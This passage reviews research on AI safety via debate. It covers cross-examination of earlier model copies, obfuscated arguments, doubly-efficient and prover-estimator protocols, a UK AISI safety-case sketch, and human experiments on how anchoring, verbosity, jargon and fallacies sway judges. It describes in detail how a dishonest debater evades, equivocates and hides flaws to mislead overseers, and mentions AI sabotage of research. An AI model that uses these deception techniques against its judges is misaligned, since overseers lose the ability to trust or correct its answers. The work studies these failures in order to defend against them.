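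These results count against the idea that adding an opponent automatically gives the judge the power described by the theorem. They are weaker evidence about narrowing, because the debaters could only show cells and couldn't, for example, claim that an edge must continue to the left and challenge the opponent to deny it. Random evidence is also unusually good here, since four random cells reveal far more about a picture than four random lines usually reveal about a book.

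### When the dishonest debater won't be pinned down

People who debate in ordinary language often avoid narrowing the dispute. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe debates between people at OpenAI about tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They couldn't reliably achieve this with free-form debates, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour.

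The dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side understood the question but asked what it meant, then added a question of its own to take control of the conversation. Dishonest debaters also broke down the problem in a misleading way and then filled in the details with true statements. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this account did worse than one who presented their own explanation.

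Barnes and colleagues therefore made narrowing part of the rules. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four short claims and then object to each other's arguments. A debater must concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the verdict on the last round decides the debate. The rules don't specify who chooses the objection, so the researchers let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder.

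This exposed another way for a dishonest debater to escape. It can use a phrase with two meanings and switch between them depending on which part of its argument is under attack. Suppose it claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It splits these into five primes up to 10 and four above 10. When the opponent disputes the five, it splits them into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in that range, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater can defend the count of two or the way it split the range, but no single meaning of "between" makes both correct.

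Here the honest debater could explain the problem. That is harder when the concept is unfamiliar and each argument is limited to 250 characters. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. If "displacement" refers only to the ice, it does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But water spills only if the ice and air together displace more than before, and they don't. When the honest debater attacked one step, the dishonest debater defended it with whichever of the two meanings made it true.

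### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution is a form of cross-examination possible with AI systems but not with people. A debater picks an earlier statement by its opponent and asks a question about it to a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it made the statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which step is under attack and can't choose the meaning that protects that step. This questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

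In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "displacement" means the displacement of the ice alone or of the ice and air together. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling water. If it says the ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. If a copy refuses to commit, for example by saying the question is badly framed, the honest debater can quote this refusal if the opponent later relies on the same claim.

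A debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote, so an opponent that answers at random risks contradicting itself. If the opponent's copies choose one meaning 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, the chance that ten answers include both is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰, or 89%. But an honest debater that misstates its meaning 2% of the time also has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in ten answers. The judge then has to decide whether a contradiction comes from dishonesty or a mistake.

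In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work through all the possible debates one at a time, keeping only one transcript in memory. With cross-examination, a debater can commit to an object far too large for any transcript. If a computation has memory states too long for the judge to read, the opponent can ask copies of the debater from early in the debate for single bits of any state. If the answers are consistent, they define the whole computation, and the opponent can find the faulty step. The judge reads only the few bits involved in that step. If the debater later changes one of those bits, the copies' answers expose the change.

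This argument assumes that each debater knows what the other knows, including how its copies will answer. For this, Barnes and colleagues rely on the debaters being copies of each other, but one copy may spend its effort on its own case and understand its opponent's poorly. The team also suspected that the game has no stable equilibrium, because a debater wants its own copies to agree with each other while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. This could make training unstable.

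Human debaters can only imitate the procedure. In one proposal, they work in teams of two. The answering debater's partner stays out of the room and later answers the same question after reading only the earlier part of the debate. The questioner's partner sees both answers, and the questioner's team wins the debate if the partner guesses which one came from the debater in the room. A reader pointed out that this rule is flawed because a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of winning should demand a guess immediately.

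Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but give no figures for judge accuracy with and without it.

### The quantum-computing debate

The quantum-computing debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* shows how an honest debater can pin down an evasive opponent without copies. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability problems, which means deciding whether any combination of a circuit's *N* yes-or-no inputs makes it output "true". Red, the dishonest debater, said this takes about *N*² steps. Blue said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. With 100 inputs, Red's answer gives about 10,000 steps, while the best-known general quantum method takes 2^(*N*/2), or about 10¹⁵.

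Red said that Shor's algorithm solves the problem quickly, but Shor's algorithm is for factoring numbers. The judge chose to examine Red's algorithm instead of hearing about a proof that quantum computers give only a modest speed-up. Red said that the algorithm starts with all inputs set to zero and gradually shifts towards a combination that works. When Blue called this too slow, Red replied that the shift grows by a constant factor at each step. Both debaters said that a calculation would settle the matter, but neither had done it.

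Blue then asked Red to define a single step exactly, as a matrix. Red first gave formulas for an "amplitude flow", then said that the full matrix was too large to write down. Blue pointed out that an exact description of the flow would determine the matrix. The judge said they couldn't follow much of this and asked for a simple claim or a piece of evidence that could settle the dispute. Red finally defined each step as taking a small amount from the amplitude of the all-zeros state and adding the same amount to the amplitude of the solution.

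An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives the probability of finding the computer in a particular state. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and Blue used the quote to show that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must always add up to 1. Red's rule keeps the sum of the amplitudes constant but generally changes the sum of their squared sizes, so the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

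Suppose the solution has amplitude 0.1. The all-zeros state then has amplitude √0.99, or about 0.99499, because the squares of the two amplitudes must add up to 1. If Red's step is 0.01, it moves 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 from the all-zeros state's amplitude to the solution's. The new amplitudes are 0.101 for the solution and about 0.99399 for the all-zeros state. Their squares are about 0.0102 and 0.9880, which add up to about 0.998, so about 0.2% of the probability has disappeared.

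Red objected that a step could conserve both the sum of the amplitudes and the sum of their squares. That is true of some steps but not of a gradual shift between two states with ordinary positive amplitudes. Two numbers with a fixed sum and a fixed sum of squares can only stay as they are or swap places. Red then said that a measurement after each step would restore the total to 1. Blue replied that the contradiction arises before the measurement, and the debate reached its word limit. Every judge who read the transcript chose Blue, the correct side.

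Blue also made a mistake in the final formula that nobody noticed, adding the small amount to the all-zeros amplitude when Red's rule subtracts it. With the same numbers, this gives a total of 1.002 instead of 0.998, so the contradiction remains. But a more alert Red could have pointed out that Blue had misstated the rule. A judge who had learned that one flaw is enough might then have ruled against the honest side.

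The debate also refuted less than the judges might have thought. It showed that Red's algorithm, as described, breaks the laws of quantum mechanics, but not that every fast algorithm is impossible. Nobody has proved that, as Blue said at the start. This algorithm's failure is good evidence against Red's answer only if Red would have presented a working algorithm had one existed.

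## Making an argument too large to check

Narrowing fails when the honest debater can't tell which part of the opponent's argument is false. A dishonest debater can deliberately cause this by building an argument with so many steps that nobody knows which one is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this as an obfuscated argument in 2020. The honest debater can say that the argument has a flaw but can't show the judge where it is.

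### How it turned up in human debates

Barnes and Christiano found the problem in the physics debates at OpenAI. Their new rules had made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still build large arguments out of short, clear claims. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they used. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they knew no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

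Irving and others warned that the best reply to a false argument might take too much computation to find. Years later, Barnes and Christiano found that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language, but their evidence is informal. They give no win rates, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

To build such an argument, a debater defending a false answer picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those two points in the same way.

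A version in formal logic shows why the debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Suppose *F* is false, and *A* is a statement equally likely to be true or false. The debater argues for *F* by claiming "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. The debater can split both claims again using new statements it is unsure about, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and the false one could be any of them.

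The debater's ignorance protects the argument. Cross-examining a copy of the debater can't reveal where the flaw is if the debater never knew.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. A critic who has to name the wrong step, and has no idea where it is, succeeds one time in a thousand. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because the critic has to guess which half contains the error about ten times in a row, and the chance of that is again about one in a thousand.

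The dishonest debater therefore wins 99.9% of these debates, and training would almost always reward it. A judge would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the flaw at least once, which is more work than checking all 1,000 steps.

A judge learns almost nothing from checking one step. A step picked at random is always correct in a sound argument, and correct 99.9% of the time in this flawed one. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, seeing one correct step should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.999), or 50.03%.

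Barnes and Christiano also let debaters state probabilities. The honest debater can then say that each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, while its opponent says 100%, or very nearly. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the truth about the step they check, the dishonest debater wins 999 times in 1,000. A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes gives the honest debater a better score on average, but the penalty applies in only about one debate in a thousand.

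### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

Sound arguments can be long too, and a dishonest debater can attack them by claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors. As evidence, it runs a standard test for prime numbers and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors below some value *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that both claims look equally plausible. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. The dishonest debater can also attack the proof by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that it can't tell which.

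Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody finds an error in the proof, there probably isn't one. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no such obvious difference between the two sides' arguments. The honest arguments were also long. In each of two examples, they had written out around 30 claims and were still less than halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, and they thought that requirement was probably unreasonable.

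The longer an argument is, the more confident a judge must be in each step to trust its conclusion. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.99% sure of each step.

One reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But an expert's reasons for suspecting obfuscation may be hard to explain. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but have no argument that would persuade a layperson.

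The problem also undermines the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE and NEXP results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano think debate can establish only answers in a much smaller class, MA. Each of these answers has a proof that is short enough for the debaters to write out in full and that a judge can check quickly using some random choices. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make its conclusion wrong. Later protocols have tried both options.

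### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the debater to write out the entire argument, down to steps that a person could check. The moves are:

1. Alice writes out every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step.

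Alice receives 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't, and Bob receives the opposite. If the argument has 1,000 written steps, Bob can check them all before he names one, so he will find the flaw. This takes him about as much work as writing the argument took Alice, and the judge still checks only one step. For an argument that takes *T* steps to carry out, each honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* units of computation. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

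This rule would defeat the trick with RSA-2048. A person can't check "There are no factors below *X*" as a single step, so the dishonest debater would have to write out the divisions, possibly around 10³⁰⁸ of them. The honest debater's proof is short enough to write down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for judgments on which people disagree. For each step that needs a human judgment, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then draw the answer at random with that probability, using randomness they generate together so that neither can control the result. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts that question to many people. Alice wins if her figure is close to the share who say yes, and loses otherwise. If Bob never objects, the final step gives the verdict.

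In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says a person would have a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find the flaw.

In this version, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable. But small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over many steps, so the proof requires that changing every probability by at most *δ* changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most *Kδ*. The number of human judgments grows with *K*² and can be very large. With the constants in the 2023 proof, even *K* = 1 would require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. The theorem is about how this number grows, and a practical system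 would need far smaller constants.

The main restriction is that there must be a complete argument that a person could check, given enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to asking a programmer to document every piece of a program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Narrowing was attractive because it seemed to avoid that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and they leave open what happens when those judgments are systematically wrong.

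### Putting a probability on every part

Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The moves are:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
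3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
5. After *d* splits, Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and a person judges the remaining claim.

Each split tests whether Bob is consistent. The protocol draws a set of true and false values from his probabilities for the subclaims, and uses the agreed rule to work out whether the claim they support would be true. Let *v* be 1 if it would and 0 if it wouldn't, and let *p* be the probability Bob gave that claim earlier. Alice receives

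*s*(*v* − *p*) / *ρ*^*k*,

and Bob loses the same amount. Here *s* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right", and *k* is the number of splits left, counting the current one. At the end, *k* is 0 and *v* is the person's verdict. The number *ρ* (rho) sets how fast the stakes rise. With *ρ* = 4, each round is worth four times the one before, so a reward for catching Bob late outweighs earlier losses. Alice also gets a small opening reward, 1 / *ρ*^(*d* + 1), if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's opening probability.

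Suppose Alice presents the 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw, splitting it into ten parts three times. Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, so he spreads his doubt evenly:

| Steps in the part Alice has picked | Chance that it contains the flaw | Bob's probability that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't pick a part where Bob's figure is too low or too high. Her expected reward is zero in every round, whatever she says about his probabilities. Bob has to treat the 1,000 steps as dependent, because if he treated them as independent, his figures would imply a 37% chance that the whole argument was sound, which would contradict his opening estimate of 0%.

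*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program probably has many bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are. Under the old rules, the reviewer had to point to a specific bug. Under the new ones, the reviewer can just give a low probability that the program is correct, and the programmer then has to offer better evidence, such as tests that show it working.

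The proof shows that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps her average reward from false answers close to zero. If Alice is honest, she can earn at least 1 / *ρ*^(*d* + 1) on average, whatever Bob does, so she does best by giving correct answers.

These guarantees require that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she uses and that Bob knows what Alice knows. Irving expects the second condition to hold when both are the same model but not when Alice is stronger. Bob's computation is only moderately greater than Alice's if each claim splits into few parts, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still benefit from lying on some of them.

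Training must also follow the order of play in the proof, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

### Stability

The most restrictive condition is stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. The original 2025 proof contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

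Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies favour it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so Bob can deny the conclusion only by being 25 percentage points too pessimistic about the average favourable study. In this case *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one bad study would change the result. Bob could then deny the conclusion by being two percentage points too pessimistic about each of the 50, and *ρ* would be 50.

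An argument that needs every step to be true is also fragile. The next table shows Alice's expected reward when she is honest, with *ρ* = 4 and three splits. In the stable argument, each claim that matters rests on a two-thirds majority. In the fragile one, all 1,000 steps are necessary and correct.

| Alice's argument | Bob agrees with her | Bob falsely denies her conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |
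| Fragile | 0.0039 | 0.0010 |

Bob wants Alice's reward to be low. He does better to tell the truth against the stable argument but to lie against the fragile one, because he can pretend that it has one hidden flaw and be only 0.1 percentage points off about the step that the person finally checks.

The protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments along with the obfuscated ones. Stability is needed only for usefulness, because a dishonest Alice can't gain by giving an unstable argument. But since the protocol rejects both kinds of argument, it hasn't solved the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, which was to tell them apart. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't handle the original examples and that it excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct. She also thinks that obfuscation may be rare in practice, and that the honest debaters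 in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question was open, and said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

A different protocol could not easily avoid the restriction. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighting his choice so that he has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false one if Alice is lying. After *d* splits, his chance of exposing her is at least 1 in *ρ*^*d*. If each claim rests on 99 papers, two-thirds of them favourable, three splits produce almost a million final claims, but Bob still catches a lie about once in 64 debates. Honesty is now the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does.

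The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't assume any pattern in their answers. For the 1,000-step argument with ten parts per split, *ρ* is 10 and *ρ*³ is 1,000, which is no better than guessing. To reduce the reliance on human judgment, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

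If an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single system whose conclusion stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments behind it are wrong. If the conclusion can survive errors in 5% of the judgments, it can be false only when more than 5% are wrong, and 60 random checks then have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The system must also show that it combined the judgments correctly, and the whole procedure has to be fixed in advance, whereas debate lets Alice decide how to split each claim as she goes. Chen and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need to assume that two models are equally capable and that one is truthful.

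### Training models on the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used questions about the QuALITY stories and three small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The prover split the claim that an answer was correct into smaller claims, and the estimator gave the probability that each was true. Both started as copies of the same model. A stronger model stood in for the human judge.

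After every round of debates, the estimator trained on the judge's labels to make its probabilities more accurate. The prover trained only after every fifth round, and was rewarded for finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers. Training took up to 100 rounds for the smallest model and 120 rounds, over four days, for the largest.

Neither side learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no upward trend. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the larger provers' rewards stayed near zero. By one measure, the smallest prover barely moved from its starting point. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's guesses were all near 50%, even though it could read the story.

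Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and say that the failures are structural and don't come from the models' size, but their results don't establish this. The smallest prover was updated once every five rounds, at most about 20 times in total, and hardly changed. This suggests that the models failed to learn the game, not that they learned it and found that it rewards lying. The estimator's training also differed from the theory, since it learned from correct labels for individual subclaims instead of the game's payoffs. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates as limitations, and they didn't test arguments with hidden flaws.

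The experiment shows a practical difficulty that the theorems leave out. The prover gets no useful reward until the estimator's probabilities are meaningful, which requires the prover to already be producing sensible subclaims. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator separately on good subclaims, and testing hidden flaws only once both sides learn reliably.

### What the safety case needs

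Buhl and colleagues show what would depend on a solution. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system does AI research inside a company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. The safety case makes four main claims:

- Debate training has taught the system to play the game nearly as well as possible.
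- A system that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
- Continued training keeps the error rate that low while the system is in use.
- The system can't cause a disaster with so few errors.

Obfuscated arguments could undermine the claim about wrong answers. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an infeasible procedure that would explore every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess each one. That procedure would expose an obfuscated argument because it would eventually reach the flawed step, but an ordinary debate might not reach it. If it doesn't, training the system to debate well would teach it to give false answers, and continued training would keep rewarding them.

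The limit on disasters depends on the same claim. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the system takes 1,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong. If sabotaging a research project takes 50 bad actions, those 10 errors aren't enough to do it. But if obfuscated arguments win debates, nothing keeps the error rate at 1%.

The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to solve this, so it also needs the system's research questions to have stable arguments. The researchers left the space for evidence of this blank in their published diagram. The sketch came from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which notes that the protocol would return no answer to questions without stable arguments, so it would be safe for every question but useful only for those with stable arguments. UK AISI also notes that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't stop a debater from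 using the same word in different senses in different subclaims. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

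## Winning by length, jargon, order and fallacy

An obfuscated argument wins because nobody can find its flaw. A debater can also win with evidence that everyone understands, by changing how it presents that evidence. It can write more, use technical words, keep returning to one striking fact, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. It may also gain from speaking first or last, although the rules usually set the order.

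Consider a story in which a diamond necklace disappears during a party. Fiona took it, and her pointed heels left marks in the bedroom carpet. The dishonest debater accuses a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. It could present this one fact in several ways (the wording is invented):

| Device | Example | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | "Start with the pockets. Do the heel marks really outweigh them?" | Later evidence seems to matter only if it can displace the first fact |
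| Verbosity | Half a page on the pockets, their depth and the cut of the suit | The case seems more complete |
| Jargon | "The garment afforded significant concealment capacity." | The debater seems more expert |
| Fallacy | "Either the colonel hid it in his pockets or it vanished into thin air." | The pockets are real, so the reader overlooks the missing alternatives |

Length clearly affects how people judge answers, even outside debate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read a model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. When a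 wrong answer came with an explanation, only 17.2% of people got the question right.

Models can be worse judges than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's and models' preferences between pairs of responses in which one had more of a feature such as length or jargon. Model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, differed most on vagueness and jargon. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that padding an answer with a repetitive list also fooled early model judges, although GPT-4 was fooled much less often than the others.

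Nobody argued the other side in these experiments. The hope behind debate is that an opponent will keep the judge's attention on the evidence.

### The detective debates

Liu and colleagues tested this with four short mysteries, including the one about the necklace. Language models wrote debates in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave one speech setting out the facts, one making its accusation and one rebutting the opponent's. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

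Each story had one debate in which neither side used a device. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to use a single device, and left the other speeches unchanged. They made two versions for each device and side, so the four stories and four devices gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The seven kinds of fallacy included false dilemmas, attacks on a distorted version of the opponent's claim, and sweeping conclusions from a single incident.

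Each participant read one debate, without the original story, and chose a side. The researchers paid 50 cents extra for a correct choice. They excluded 31 people who read implausibly fast or couldn't say what the story was about. That left 369 participants, of whom 72 had read a plain debate and 297 had read a debate with a device.

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a device, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards the side using the device was half of this 17.2-point gap, or 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

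The researchers obtained the 8.6 points from a logistic regression. They coded each debate as +1 if A used a device, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. They estimated that each step up this scale multiplies the odds that a reader chooses A by 1.44.

This assumes that a device changes the odds equally whichever side uses it, but in the raw figures the effect seems to depend on the side. Compared with the plain debates, of which A won 70.8%, using a device raised B's win rate by about 21 percentage points and lowered A's by about four. So few people read the plain debates that some of this difference may be chance, but there could also be a real difference that the average doesn't show.

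All four devices moved verdicts in the same direction:

| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval | Readers who identified both the side and the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 8% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 21% |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 8% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 8% |

Only about 75 people judged each device, so none of these shifts is statistically significant on its own, and the study can't show which device is strongest.

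The verbosity result also measures more than length, because the longer speeches contained a second reason with its own facts. A reader who finds two reasons more convincing than one isn't necessarily making a mistake. In one of these debates, the verbose side accused the colonel, and a participant who chose that side wrote that his pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". This participant compared the evidence and reached the wrong answer, and the number of words perhaps had little influence.

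### Which side gains more

Liu and colleagues don't report separate effects for the honest and dishonest sides, but the counts in their appendices are enough to estimate them.

Of the 297 people who read a debate in which one side used a device, 153 chose the correct side and 174 chose the side using the device. Suppose the correct side used it for 148 readers and the wrong side for 149, which is about the even split the researchers planned. Let *x* be the number of readers in the first group who chose correctly, and *y* the number in the second. Then *x* + *y* = 153. The readers who chose the side with the device are the *x* who chose correctly in the first group and the 149 − *y* who chose wrongly in the second, so *x* + 149 − *y* = 174. This gives *x* = 89 and *y* = 64. On this assumption, 89 of 148 readers chose correctly when the correct side used the device, and 64 of 149 did when the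 wrong side used it.

| | Correct side uses a device | Neither side does | Wrong side uses a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 60% | 51% | 43% |

The devices therefore raised accuracy by about nine points when the honest debater used them (*h*) and lowered it by about eight when the dishonest debater did (*d*). Their truth advantage, *h* − *d*, is close to zero. This estimate is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of about ±26 points, mainly because there were few plain debates.

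The researchers didn't test debates in which both sides use devices. If the truth advantage really is zero, the effects should roughly cancel out, although in a short speech the devices may leave less room for evidence. Fallacies might help the dishonest side more, since an honest debater usually has valid reasons available, but there were too few readers per device to check this.

The researchers kept the opponent's speeches the same in every version of the debate, so the opponent never translated the jargon or pointed out the fallacy. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect.

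The researchers also selected debates in which the devices worked on models. Six language models judged each version, and the researchers kept it only if the device made at least one model switch to the side using it and made none switch away. Otherwise they generated a new version. In the versions they kept, the models were right 78% of the time when the correct side used a device and 28% when the wrong side did, compared with 54% in the plain debates. This selection guaranteed a large effect on the models, and it probably inflated the effect on people too, because the models' choices partly predict people's choices.

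However, the debaters used these devices because they were instructed to. A model trained to persuade human judges might find more effective versions, or different devices.

### Noticing the device

After the verdict, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed biased debating, meaning features of an argument's style or reasoning that might sway a judge. 55% of those who had read a debate with a device said yes, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30% correctly identified the side using the device. Those participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

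This is only a correlation, and the causation may be reversed. People were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, so they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the biased side were also no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). This is expected if the devices don't favor the truthful side, because a judge who distrusts jargon will then reject correct answers about as often as wrong ones.

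Neither experience of judging or taking part in debates nor familiarity with the device reliably protected participants. Confidence did not predict accuracy either, and participants who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Confidence was more informative in the experiments of Carro and colleagues, where debaters were not instructed to use such devices. Accuracy rose from 61% among all judges to 75% among those who were at least 85% confident after the debate. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but anyone relying only on judges' most confident verdicts should first check that confidence still tracks accuracy when debaters are manipulative.

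Liu and colleagues also analysed 242 written explanations. Participants who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This too is a correlation, and nearly all of the physical-evidence explanations came from two of the four stories. In the one about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% against 76%). The advantage came from the necklace story, where they were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. The heel marks were the decisive clue in that story, so people who paid attention to them did well. Physical evidence might be a poor guide if the culprit had planted it.

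Paying attention to physical evidence did not protect people from the devices either. People who cited such evidence sided with the debater using a device 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave an explanation.

The researchers suggest that, before deciding, judges complete a checklist with separate questions about evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. Similar checklists have made courtroom decisions more consistent, but the researchers haven't tested one in debates.

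### Speaking first

Speaking order had a larger effect than any of the devices. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

However, the correct side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may reflect differences between the stories. The table compares the stories, using two other indications of how hard each one was. Readers on a mystery website voted on each suspect's guilt after reading the whole story, and the six models judged the plain debates. The last column covers only participants who explained their verdicts.

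| Story | Correct side spoke | Website readers who found the culprit guilty | Models right about the plain debate | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 82% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 58% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 66% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 88% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

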